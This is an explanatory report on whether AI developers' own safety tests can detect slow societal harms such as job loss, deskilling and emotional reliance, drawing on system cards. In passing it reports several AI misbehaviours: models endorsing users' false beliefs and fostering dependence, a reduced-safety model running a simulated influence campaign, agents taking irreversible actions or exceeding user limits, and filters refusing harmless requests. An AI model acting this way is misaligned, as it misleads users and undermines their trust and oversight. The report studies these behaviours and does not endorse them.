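# Can AI developers' own safety tests detect gradual harm to society?

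## Developer safety tests and slow harms to society

A developer-run evaluation, also called a first-party evaluation, is a safety test that the company building an AI model designs, runs and reports itself. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run many of these tests before they release a model, and publish the results in a document called a system card. Most of the tests look for harm in what a model writes, such as abuse, leaked private data or instructions for making a weapon. Some of the harms that people fear from AI would instead build up over years across a whole society, as jobs disappear, public knowledge gets worse, and people and organisations lose skills.

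The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on companies' own safety tests. Decision-makers can easily overlook a slow harm that no test is designed to detect.

### How a test works

In the Google DeepMind paper *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) write that every directed test has four steps. Testers choose a target, turn it into something they can measure, take the measurement, and judge the result.

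A company might decide to test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. (A category of harm that the developer has chosen and defined is called a self-defined dimension.) The company's staff write a set of prompts, say 500 requests that an attacker might make, and a rule for marking the answers. A grader, either a human expert or another AI model following written instructions, marks whether each of the model's answers would give real help, and the marks add up to a score. People at the company then compare the score with a threshold and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons.

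A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In red-teaming, testers adapt their attacks as they learn how the model reacts. In a third-party evaluation, someone other than the developer tests the model, with or without the developer's funding or permission.

A test can go wrong at any step, but choosing how to measure its target is especially easy to get wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a test for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including the harmless pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". Bengio and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs 10 to 30 percentage points more often,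 yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

### What makes a harm gradual

Gradual structural harm accumulates over months or years and spreads across many people and many products, so each person's share may be tiny. It depends on other people's choices, such as an employer's decision about whom to hire. It can be detected only by comparison with what would have happened without the AI system.

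An accountancy firm that used to hire twenty trainees a year now hires five, because an AI model drafts the routine accounts. The firm dismisses nobody, but this is still labour displacement, which is the loss of jobs, hours, pay or entry-level openings because AI does the work. The people who lose out are those the firm would otherwise have hired, whom it never met. Counting them would require knowing how many trainees the firm would have hired without the model in that year's economy.

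Epistemic degradation is a decline in how well a society forms, checks and shares true beliefs. If millions of people who once compared several sources now ask one assistant, and it is slightly wrong about a point of history, each of them picks up a small error. The harm to society is larger, because people who might have corrected one another now share the mistake.

Institutional deskilling is an organisation's loss of the trained people and practices it needs to do or check its work without AI. For example, a city's engineering office might use a model that is good at checking the load calculations for its bridges. If the engineers who can do the checks by hand retire and their successors never learn how, then fifteen years later nobody in the office will be able to tell whether the model has made a mistake.

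A grader shown any one answer from the engineering office will rightly pass it, because the harm is in the state of the office as a whole. Weapon instructions from a model are much easier to test for, since the dangerous content is in the text and an expert can recognise it during the test.

Adding more prompts does not close this gap. A larger sample helps testers find bad answers that are rare. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who use 1,000 prompts will miss the problem about nine times in ten, but with 50,000 prompts they will almost certainly find it. In the engineering office, there may be no bad answer to find, however many answers the testers read.

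Weapons tests also need a counterfactual, since an attacker might have found the same instructions in a library. Testers can create one by giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine. They can't do the same for an entire economy, because there is no second economy without the model to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This measure can miss slow harms. If ten models in a row each displace slightly more work than the last, each may look harmless compared with its predecessor while the total keeps growing.

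### Predicting, noticing and attributing

People use the word "detect" for three tasks that call for different evidence.

Predicting a harm means saying before release that a model will cause people to lose jobs or skills once it is widely used. This is difficult, but Weidinger and colleagues list forecasts, simulations, pilot studies and the record of comparable technologies as possible methods. Researchers could also try a removal test, in which they let people work with AI help for a period, take the help away, and measure what those people can still do. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper arguing for outside oversight of AI testing, calls harms such as skill displacement "undetectable in principle" by fixed pre-release rules for marking a model's content. This seems right about the marking rules, since scoring a model's answers doesn't measure what happens to a person over six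 months. But a company could still learn something before launch by running a six-month trial with volunteers, if it were willing to wait. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Noticing a harm while it happens requires post-release monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a model's effects after people have begun to use it. A statistics office can notice that firms are hiring fewer trainees without any theory of why. However, *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, warns that displacement may become visible in tax receipts or political anger only after it has deeply damaged institutions. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers lack methods to measure whether many people's weakened judgement could add up to failures in whole institutions, a possibility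 they call highly speculative.

Attributing a harm means tracing it to a particular model or company. Weidinger and colleagues draw a comparison with the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before anyone had evidence for it. Harms from AI may be even harder to trace. The would-be trainee cannot tell which model was responsible for the lost opening, and the firm may use products from three suppliers. A company has less reason to look for harms that cannot be attributed to it. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that private firms have weaker incentives to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

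A company can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the others. For example, it might notice from its own records that users now hand over whole assignments instead of asking for advice, but not know whether those users' employers have stopped hiring.

### Where the tests cluster

The claim that safety tests concentrate in the wrong place for such harms comes largely from Weidinger and colleagues, who sorted tests into three layers by what they examine. Tests at the capability layer examine the AI system and its parts, mostly through its outputs. Tests at the human interaction layer examine people using the system, and tests at the systemic impact layer examine effects on the economy, public institutions and the natural environment. For false information, a capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods. An experiment with users can measure whether people believe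 them, which depends on who the users are and how the product presents its answers. Finding out whether a country's trust in its shared news sources is declining requires studying the country itself, because the outcome depends on things like the strength of its fact-checking organisations.

The layers are not stages in time. For example, a study of how earlier office software affected employment belongs to the systemic layer, but researchers could do it before a new model exists.

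Weidinger and colleagues then collected every safety test of generative AI known to them by 10 October 2023 and assigned each one to a layer. Most belonged to the capability layer, and three quarters examined only text. Coverage was thinnest for leaks of private or hazardous information, for human autonomy, and for socioeconomic and environmental harm. The last two areas would include lost skills and lost jobs. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), much the same team, counted more than 200 tests. They again found that many risks had no test and that most tests ignored the setting in which people use a model. These reviews describe the field as it stood at the time. They included a method only if someone had already applied it to generative AI, so they left out techniques that researchers had used only on other technologies.

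Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail, from 0 for no mention of a topic to 3 for enough detail that a reader could properly interpret the report. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison probably favors the outside evaluations, because the researchers found many of them by searching for each topic by name, whereas a developer scored zero for leaving a topic out. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was.

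Reuel and colleagues did not count slow harms. They covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and energy use, that a developer can assess without knowing how people will apply the model. They excluded effects on society, such as inequality and changes in employment, because those depend on deployment. One of the seven topics has "labor" in its name, but it concerns the conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A separate survey, *Brainrot* (2026), reviewed company documents and papers from leading AI conferences and concluded that both had largely overlooked deskilling, the loss of skills.

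Developers neglect slow harms partly because nobody has a good ready-made test for them, and partly because of incentives. One employee of a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only when they help to sell the product, when they affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Developers may also be the wrong people for some of this work. Weidinger and colleagues give model builders the main responsibility for testing capabilities and application makers the main responsibility for studying users. They suggest that governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge, public data and a longer horizon. But the same company often builds the model and sells the application, so it holds the usage records that outsiders would need.

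Weidinger and colleagues also describe a timing problem, which they take from the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know little about its effects, and by the time they know more, change has become difficult. Developers can soften this dilemma by updating software after release, but an update does not restore the expertise lost when engineers retire.

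*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that benchmarks cover specific behaviours of a model in isolation, and that a strong result may give people a false sense of security that draws attention away from systemic risks.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most far-reaching version of the worry. (Anthropic's later term "situational disempowerment" is narrower and concerns single conversations.) The paper starts with why large institutions serve people at all. People control them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit control because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, and both must therefore keep people tolerably content.

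As AI takes over labour and thinking, institutions need people less, and the implicit pressure on them to serve people weakens. This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms that keep humans in jobs AI does more cheaply lose ground to firms that do not, and states face similar competition. Losing influence in one area also makes people lose it in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a practically irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and every model along the way might pass its safety tests.

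This argument is about incentives, and present data can neither confirm nor refute its later stages. For the first stage, the evidence Bengio and colleagues gathered up to December 2025 showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out society's response. In them, each loss makes the next more likely while the public only watches. Historically, people have made sense of new machines, organised and fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck for limits on the use of AI in 2023. Governments also differ, so Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different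 paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee one global outcome.

The objection is a good argument against any claim that the slide is inevitable, but a weaker source of reassurance. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects that conflict over AI could itself be among the worst disruptions. Resistance also depends on what people believe is happening to them. Jedlička thinks that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public blames it. Workers might strike against AI over jobs lost to bad management, or accept losses that AI did cause because nobody had identified it as the cause.

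## What the Claude Opus 5.5 system card tests, and who decides the list

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and published a system card for it. Anthropic promotes the language model for coding and office work. The company's recent system cards are about 200 pages each. If Anthropic tested its models for slow harms before release, a reader would expect to find the results in these cards.

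### Weapons, AI research and cyberattacks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 begins with the Responsible Scaling Policy, rules the company wrote for itself to manage catastrophic risks. The policy sets thresholds for specified dangerous abilities, and Anthropic needs matching protections to release a model that reaches one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Opus 5, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

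Some of the evidence comes from automated tests and some from exercises with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes one exercise from the card for a stronger model that Anthropic released in November. Participants, including specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, worked on hard research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

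Anthropic also tests whether a model could automate AI research. The worry is that AI that builds better AI might advance faster than people can make it safe. The company concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined the same question before the release. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days, and METR set it five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

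The cyber tests measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software. On every test that Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company offers only to vetted customers. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. It still widened the safety margin of its filters for a time, which meant blocking more harmless requests.

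### Forbidden requests, vulnerable users and bias

Anthropic's Usage Policy lists what customers may not do with its models. To test a model, staff send requests that break the policy and count how often the response is harmless. They also send innocent requests on sensitive subjects to check that the model does not refuse too often. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion.

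Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, describes this part of the testing in more detail. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively.) The tests of user wellbeing cover child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. They examine how the model talks with a person who is already at risk. Under bias and integrity, Anthropic measures whether the model is even-handed about politics, whether it falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open, and how it handles elections. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 and scored slightly lower on the election tests, though that difference was within the margin of error.

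### Agents and alignment

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or operating a web browser. Anthropic tests whether people can use its agents for malicious purposes, and whether an attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in something it reads (prompt injection). Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests least often. In another test, a version of the model with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated influence campaign, doing better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

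The alignment tests examine whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic mainly uses an automated audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores of any model the company has audited this way. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed limits users had set.

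### Jobs, skills and public knowledge

No chapter or subsection of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card is about job losses, lost skills or the state of public knowledge. The November card that Mowshowitz reviewed keeps the same safety chapters in the same order. But headings are only a rough guide to a card's contents, and several individual tests come close to testing for a slow harm.

Anthropic measures whether its models can replace certain workers, and treats substitution in these jobs as a warning of catastrophe. The threshold for AI research depends on whether a model could substitute for the company's own scientists, and the CB-2 threshold on whether it could substitute for a rare weapons specialist. The card for Mythos 5.1 also reports six benchmarks of professional work, including legal and office tasks, but presents them as measures of what the model can do for customers. The launch page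 for Opus 5.5 describes a tester who moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks.

An economist worried about displacement could use those same benchmark scores to estimate how much paid work is now open to automation, but not whether workers will be harmed. Saved labour harms workers only if employers respond by hiring fewer of them and those workers can't find comparable jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for caution in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam tests recall of legal knowledge far more than the skills lawyers use at work. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a court filing, have no single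 right answer and are therefore the hardest to score. Newer benchmarks with longer and more realistic assignments may narrow this gap, but they still can't show what a law firm will do with the time it saves.

The closest test for skill loss is the weapons exercise, which compares what people achieve with a model to what they could achieve without it. For a removal test, Anthropic would also have to bring the participants back after months of using the model and set them a similar problem with no AI help. The company evidently knows how to recruit specialists, give them long assignments and grade the results, but time is a harder problem. A six-month trial begun when Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July would still have been running when it released Fable 5.1, then Opus 5.5, then Fable 5.2.

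Several tests are relevant to public knowledge. In one set, the model must answer factual questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. In a net score, an extra right answer offsets an extra wrong one. But when millions of people consult the same model, a few errors about an important subject might matter more than many correct answers about trivia, especially if people have stopped checking.

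The influence campaign test concerns deliberate deception of the public, not the gradual effects of ordinary use. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for strong models and its targets were simulated people. If simulated people cannot show whether one planned campaign would work, they are an even weaker guide to how years of everyday questions and answers will affect a country's shared knowledge.

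### Cards from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026 that the company has since replaced, has a similar core set of tests. It gives scores from 0 to 1 for how well the model avoids forbidden content, with separate scores for harassment, extremism, hate, self-harm, violence and sexual material. The hate score of 0.868 looked like a decline, but OpenAI investigated and found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. So even when harm is visible in the text, a score can mislead until someone reads the answers behind it.

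OpenAI also estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in response to prompts that resemble its real traffic, using conversations from which it had removed identifying details. These prompts reflect how people use the product better than ones staff invent, but OpenAI is still counting individual bad answers. In the same card, OpenAI says that, with some exceptions, it ran its tests in an "offline setting", away from the live product. It has separately published a score for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which is closer to a slow harm than anything on the list of forbidden content.

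Google has sometimes disclosed much less. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it named many tests without giving their results. Mowshowitz complained about this in *Claude Opus 4.5*, but he found the same evasion in several places in Anthropic's card of the same month, which was about 150 pages long. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, so this example is weak evidence of its current practice, but it shows that a company can decide which results to publish as well as which tests to run.

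### How a harm gets on the list

At Anthropic a harm can enter the card by several routes, and each route suits some harms better than others.

The Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a weapon that kills thousands of people. A fall in trainee hiring would not qualify in any single year, because each year's fall is too small.

The Usage Policy leads to tests of forbidden requests. These tests exclude almost all slow harms, which come mostly from permitted use. For example, an accountancy firm that asks Opus 5.5 to draft routine accounts breaks no rule and is using the product as Anthropic intends. If such requests contribute to gradual harm, testers cannot detect it with a set of prohibited prompts.

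For Opus 5.5, Anthropic also broadened its alignment tests to include scenarios modelled on real incidents. When an agent deletes a customer's database, there is a dated, logged event to model, but an engineering office can slowly lose its expertise with no comparable event until a bridge fails, and perhaps not even then. Legal requirements also add tests, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for the European and Californian rules on AI risk.

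Finally, the company can include a subject simply because it thinks the subject matters. The clearest example is model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has experiences or interests that deserve moral concern. Anthropic gave it 27 pages in the Mythos 5.1 card, including automated interviews about the model's own circumstances. The model's positive answers often came with the caveat that training might have shaped them. Anthropic published the interviews even though it is an open question whether they measure welfare at all.

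The chapter suggests that slow harms are missing for some reason besides the difficulty of measuring them. A more plausible explanation is that they are impractical to test before release. Anthropic can run almost every test on the list before releasing a model, with a limited number of outside participants. Staff can interview the model in their own offices, ask it for weapon designs, or put it through simulated scenarios. But a study of hiring needs employers, and a study of lost skill takes months.

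Besides choosing what to test, the company decides where the thresholds lie. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the weapons threshold had earlier covered significant help to attackers in general. Under the new wording, a model crosses it only by substituting for scarce, world-class expertise. Mowshowitz objects that this threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that Anthropic's card called the change a clarification although the policy itself called it a revision.

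There may be good reasons for such a change. A threshold is of no use to the company if every new model crosses it, and experience can show that a definition was too vague. But the people who decide how dangerous a model must be to trigger stronger protections also stand to gain from its release. In a review of the November card, Mowshowitz described how borderline cases are decided: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz accepts that this usually leads to good decisions, but disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3.

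### Measurable, and instantaneous or irremediable

OpenAI gave explicit criteria for choosing risks in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Among other things, a risk had to be measurable, so that OpenAI could test for an ability closely linked to the harm. It also had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the severe harm at once or that no feasible remedy would exist.

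The reasoning behind these conditions is sound. A company should hold back a model when waiting to see what happens would be disastrous. If a harm develops slowly and can be repaired, people can observe it and respond. But this argument depends on somebody observing the harm, and it holds better for some slow harms than for others.

Labour displacement does not meet the criterion, however large it might become, because it is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable. Governments can retrain workers, subsidise trainee posts or compensate people who lose out. A young accountant who never gets a first job may not recover the lost years, but the criterion concerns whether a remedy is feasible.

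A decline in public knowledge would probably fail as well. People can correct a shared error if they notice it, and schools can teach students to check sources. It is also hard to measure before release, since a model's error rate does not measure what people come to believe.

Institutional deskilling is the most awkward case for this criterion. Once the last engineer who can check a bridge by hand has retired, the office may have no quick way to recover the skill, so the harm looks irremediable. Until then, the office still has some experienced engineers and could train new ones, so a company that applies the criterion at each model release will keep finding that the harm can be remedied. By the time that finding changes, the models that did most of the damage may have been off the market for years.

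Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is a loss of human influence that people could not in practice reverse, so it would satisfy the "irremediable" criterion. But it fails the measurability criterion because nobody has a test of a single model that closely tracks it.

These two criteria are especially hard for slow harms to meet together, because such harms become easier to measure as they advance but harder to prevent or remedy.

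In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, the risks for which the framework set formal thresholds. Persuasion was the category closest to public knowledge. A high persuasion score would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards, though OpenAI could still study persuasion and prohibit covert political campaigns. Anthropic had a threshold for harmful manipulation in 2026, as the Mythos 5.1 card shows. The two companies had similar products but gave the same risk a different status, as one would expect when each writes its own list.

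### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself, as developers usually do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 public system cards, traced 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and a small group of outside evaluators, working across companies, ran the rest. Developers funded some of the evaluators that tested their models. A few charitable, corporate and government sources supplied most of the money.

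The figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the real network may be larger. They also give every evaluation equal weight, although ten days of outside probing could matter more to a release decision than a dozen routine benchmarks.

Outside tests also vary in how independent they are. METR examined Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR disclosed both arrangements at the top of its reports. Developers have a legitimate reason to check that an outsider does not reveal trade secrets or security flaws, but a communications department is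 an odd choice for that job because its usual task is to protect the company's reputation.

Evaluators that accept such terms get access in return that the public never has. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and let METR see the model's unedited reasoning. An evaluator that insisted on complete freedom to publish might not get enough access to find anything worth publishing.

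More outside testing would help catch companies that judge their own work too generously, but it would not by itself add a slow harm to the list of subjects tested. Even if outsiders had run all 519 evaluations, the cards could still have covered the same subjects. METR's questions about Opus 5.5 concerned the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic, a subject Anthropic had already chosen for its own thresholds. METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with a specific threshold, or to assess its alignment.

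The conflict of interest is also stronger for slow harms than for weapons. When Anthropic finds that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it can block a small class of requests and sell the model to everyone else. If it found instead that the model would eliminate half of all trainee posts in accountancy, no filter would help, because customers pay for the same work that replaces the trainees. Anthropic would have to sell less of the product or support public policies that make it more expensive. A company therefore has a strong reason not to publish such a finding, and a reason not to test for it if it expects that result.

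The interviews by Reuel and colleagues, which linked disclosure to sales and regulation, fit this account. So does their finding that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time, even though a developer can assess both without studying a whole society. This decline gives little reason to expect companies to take on the harder subjects unprompted.

### The case for a narrow card

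A defender of the system card can reply that this asks too much of it. Engineers crash-test a car to learn whether the people inside would survive, not whether the car will add to congestion or put a bus company out of business. Transport authorities study traffic, rather than carmakers doing so, because it depends on all the cars on the road, the road network, fuel prices and where people live.

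Narayanan and Kapoor give a deeper reason for dividing the work this way, arguing that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. Before a new method affects an economy, someone has to build products around it, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged whole buildings around the production line, and nearly forty years passed between Edison's first power station and clear productivity gains.

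Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. That forecast may prove far too slow, but even if firms reorganise within two years, they will do it after the release. The facts that determine whether trainee accountants lose their jobs because of Opus 5.5 did not exist on 22 September, so no test on that day could have found them.

Tests can fail even at much narrower jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, even though it was supposed to give the first warning. If a company can overlook this flaw in a product with one purpose, AI developers have little hope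 of testing in advance how a general model will affect every workplace.

Reuel and colleagues draw the same boundary, reasoning that the builders of a base model often don't know enough about the settings in which people will use it. But they think evaluations of models and evaluations of society depend on each other. Tests of a model can flag a possible harm, and studies of society show whether and how it appears.

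The defence seems right about measurement, and the conflict of interest strengthens it. If Anthropic has a financial reason to underestimate job losses, the public should not want Anthropic to estimate them. A labour ministry or a university is better placed to do so.

This defence is only partial, because developers already test for dangers that depend on other people's choices. Opus 5.5 cannot cause an epidemic unless somebody decides to make a pathogen and succeeds in spreading it, so Anthropic tests the model's contribution. It could do the same for slow harms. Before release, it could measure how much of a trainee accountant's work the model completes without correction, and at what price, and check whether the model makes the same mistakes as competing models. These measurements would not detect displacement or a decline in public knowledge, but they would help outside researchers decide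 where to look first.

Accepting the defence also changes how people should use a system card. Good results in the Opus 5.5 card are evidence that the model resists certain kinds of misuse and behaves well in certain simulations. They are not evidence either way about trainee hiring or the skills of bridge engineers, so a minister would be wrong to cite the card as proof that the model is safe for society. Anthropic could make that mistake less likely by listing on the first page the kinds of harm it has not tried to assess.

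Someone other than the developers must then do the rest of the work, with a budget and staff in place before the harm is obvious. The comparison with cars is less favourable to developers here, because governments and consumer organisations set the best-known crash tests, and a carmaker cannot drop one because its latest model does badly. Traffic is also easy to observe, since anyone can count vehicles from the roadside. A labour ministry has no similar way to observe the tasks that accountancy firms give to Opus 5.5, and it will have to guess at much of this use until Anthropic and its competitors share their usage records.

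## OpenAI's score for emotional reliance on ChatGPT

Some people turn to ChatGPT for company. A man who used to phone his brother after a bad day might type to the chatbot instead, and a year later he might hardly speak to his brother, even if every conversation with ChatGPT was kind and sensible. This emotional reliance affects private life rather than jobs, professional skill or public knowledge, but it builds up just as gradually. OpenAI published a score for it in October 2025.

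### From a policy to a score

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide that distinguishes healthy use of the chatbot from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The guide also explains what makes a reply to such a person good or bad.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with this project and with related work on psychosis and suicide. They wrote ideal replies and rated different models' replies, among other tasks. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and random guessing would have produced agreement half the time.

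OpenAI then assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations. A random sample of traffic would have included few relevant cases, because the company estimates that only about three messages in 10,000 suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It chose cases that existing models had not handled well, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use. Even so, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of such attachment in a given week, which would be 750,000 people based on the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in April 2025.

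An AI grader then decides whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that do not break it. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 and the 3 October version scored 0.976. The share of replies that broke the policy therefore fell from 49.3% to 2.4%.

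The size of that jump calls for some caution. When testers pick questions that earlier models got wrong, a new model will tend to do better partly because some of the old failures were bad luck. OpenAI also used its guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the score partly measures how well the model learned the company's rules.

### A reply and a person

The score measures reasonably well whether replies follow OpenAI's policy, but it is a much weaker measure of emotional reliance, which is a change in a person over weeks or months.

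One of OpenAI's examples of a good reply illustrates the difference. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, "not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. It also says it is available at any time, and ends by asking why conversations with it feel easier. A thoughtful friend might ask the same question, but it also invites the user to keep chatting. Nobody can tell from the reply whether the user will phone someone that evening or stay and answer.

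Suppose a company has two models, A and B, which both score 0.97. Model A's users talk to it for 20 minutes a day in both January and June. Model B is funnier and better at remembering what users told it, so by June its users talk to it for 40 minutes a day, and some of them have stopped going out on Fridays. Model B never discourages anyone from seeing friends. The test cannot distinguish the two models because it grades only what a model writes next in an existing conversation, and does not measure how many conversations people have or what they give up to have them.

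Even the number of bad replies could differ between two models with the same score. If 3% of replies to vulnerable users break the policy under both models, a user who sends twice as many messages to one of them will receive twice as many bad replies from it.

The score can also overstate the risk of reliance. A model that clumsily tells users it will always love them would fail the test, but many people might find it creepy and close the app. Measuring time spent in the app would not solve the problem either, since someone who doubles their use may be using the chatbot to learn Spanish. Researchers have to ask people about their lives, and repeat the questions later, to find out whether they have come to rely on a chatbot.

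### What the test became in 2026

OpenAI soon made its test for emotional reliance part of the baseline safety review before release, as it explained in its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1.

By August 2026, OpenAI had also changed the test. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for updated ChatGPT models, describes a version in which the model talks with a simulated user who reacts to what it writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The grader marks every reply instead of only the last one, which should catch a model that starts well but slips after prolonged flattery. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the previous default model, and OpenAI considered the two largely comparable.

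Small differences in a score for single replies can matter more in a long conversation. If failures occurred at random, a 30-reply conversation would have about a 28% chance of containing at least one failure at a score of 0.989, and about a 70% chance at 0.961. The real figures are probably much lower, because failures cluster in certain conversations and OpenAI designed its simulated users to be difficult.

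OpenAI now reports a separate score for users under 18, for whom its rules on emotional reliance are stricter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on that test, not significantly different from earlier models' scores. Voice models have done worse. In July, OpenAI reported that its new main voice model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the previous one. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed the main metric "safe completion rate" and reported an improvement on the emotional reliance test for under-18s.

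Testing a simulated conversation comes closer to measuring emotional reliance than testing a single reply, but the simulated user has no family or social life, so the test can't show whether using ChatGPT would lead a real person to withdraw from theirs.

The frequent changes also make slow harms harder to track. OpenAI warns readers not to generally compare scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations keep changing. It reruns some older models on the current test, which is enough for choosing between a new model and the last one. But measuring whether people had become more reliant on ChatGPT over five years would require the same measurement each year. Outsiders could in principle maintain a more stable measure, and ImpactBench, a benchmark built outside the companies, has its own metrics for similar behaviour.

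### The trial with the MIT Media Lab

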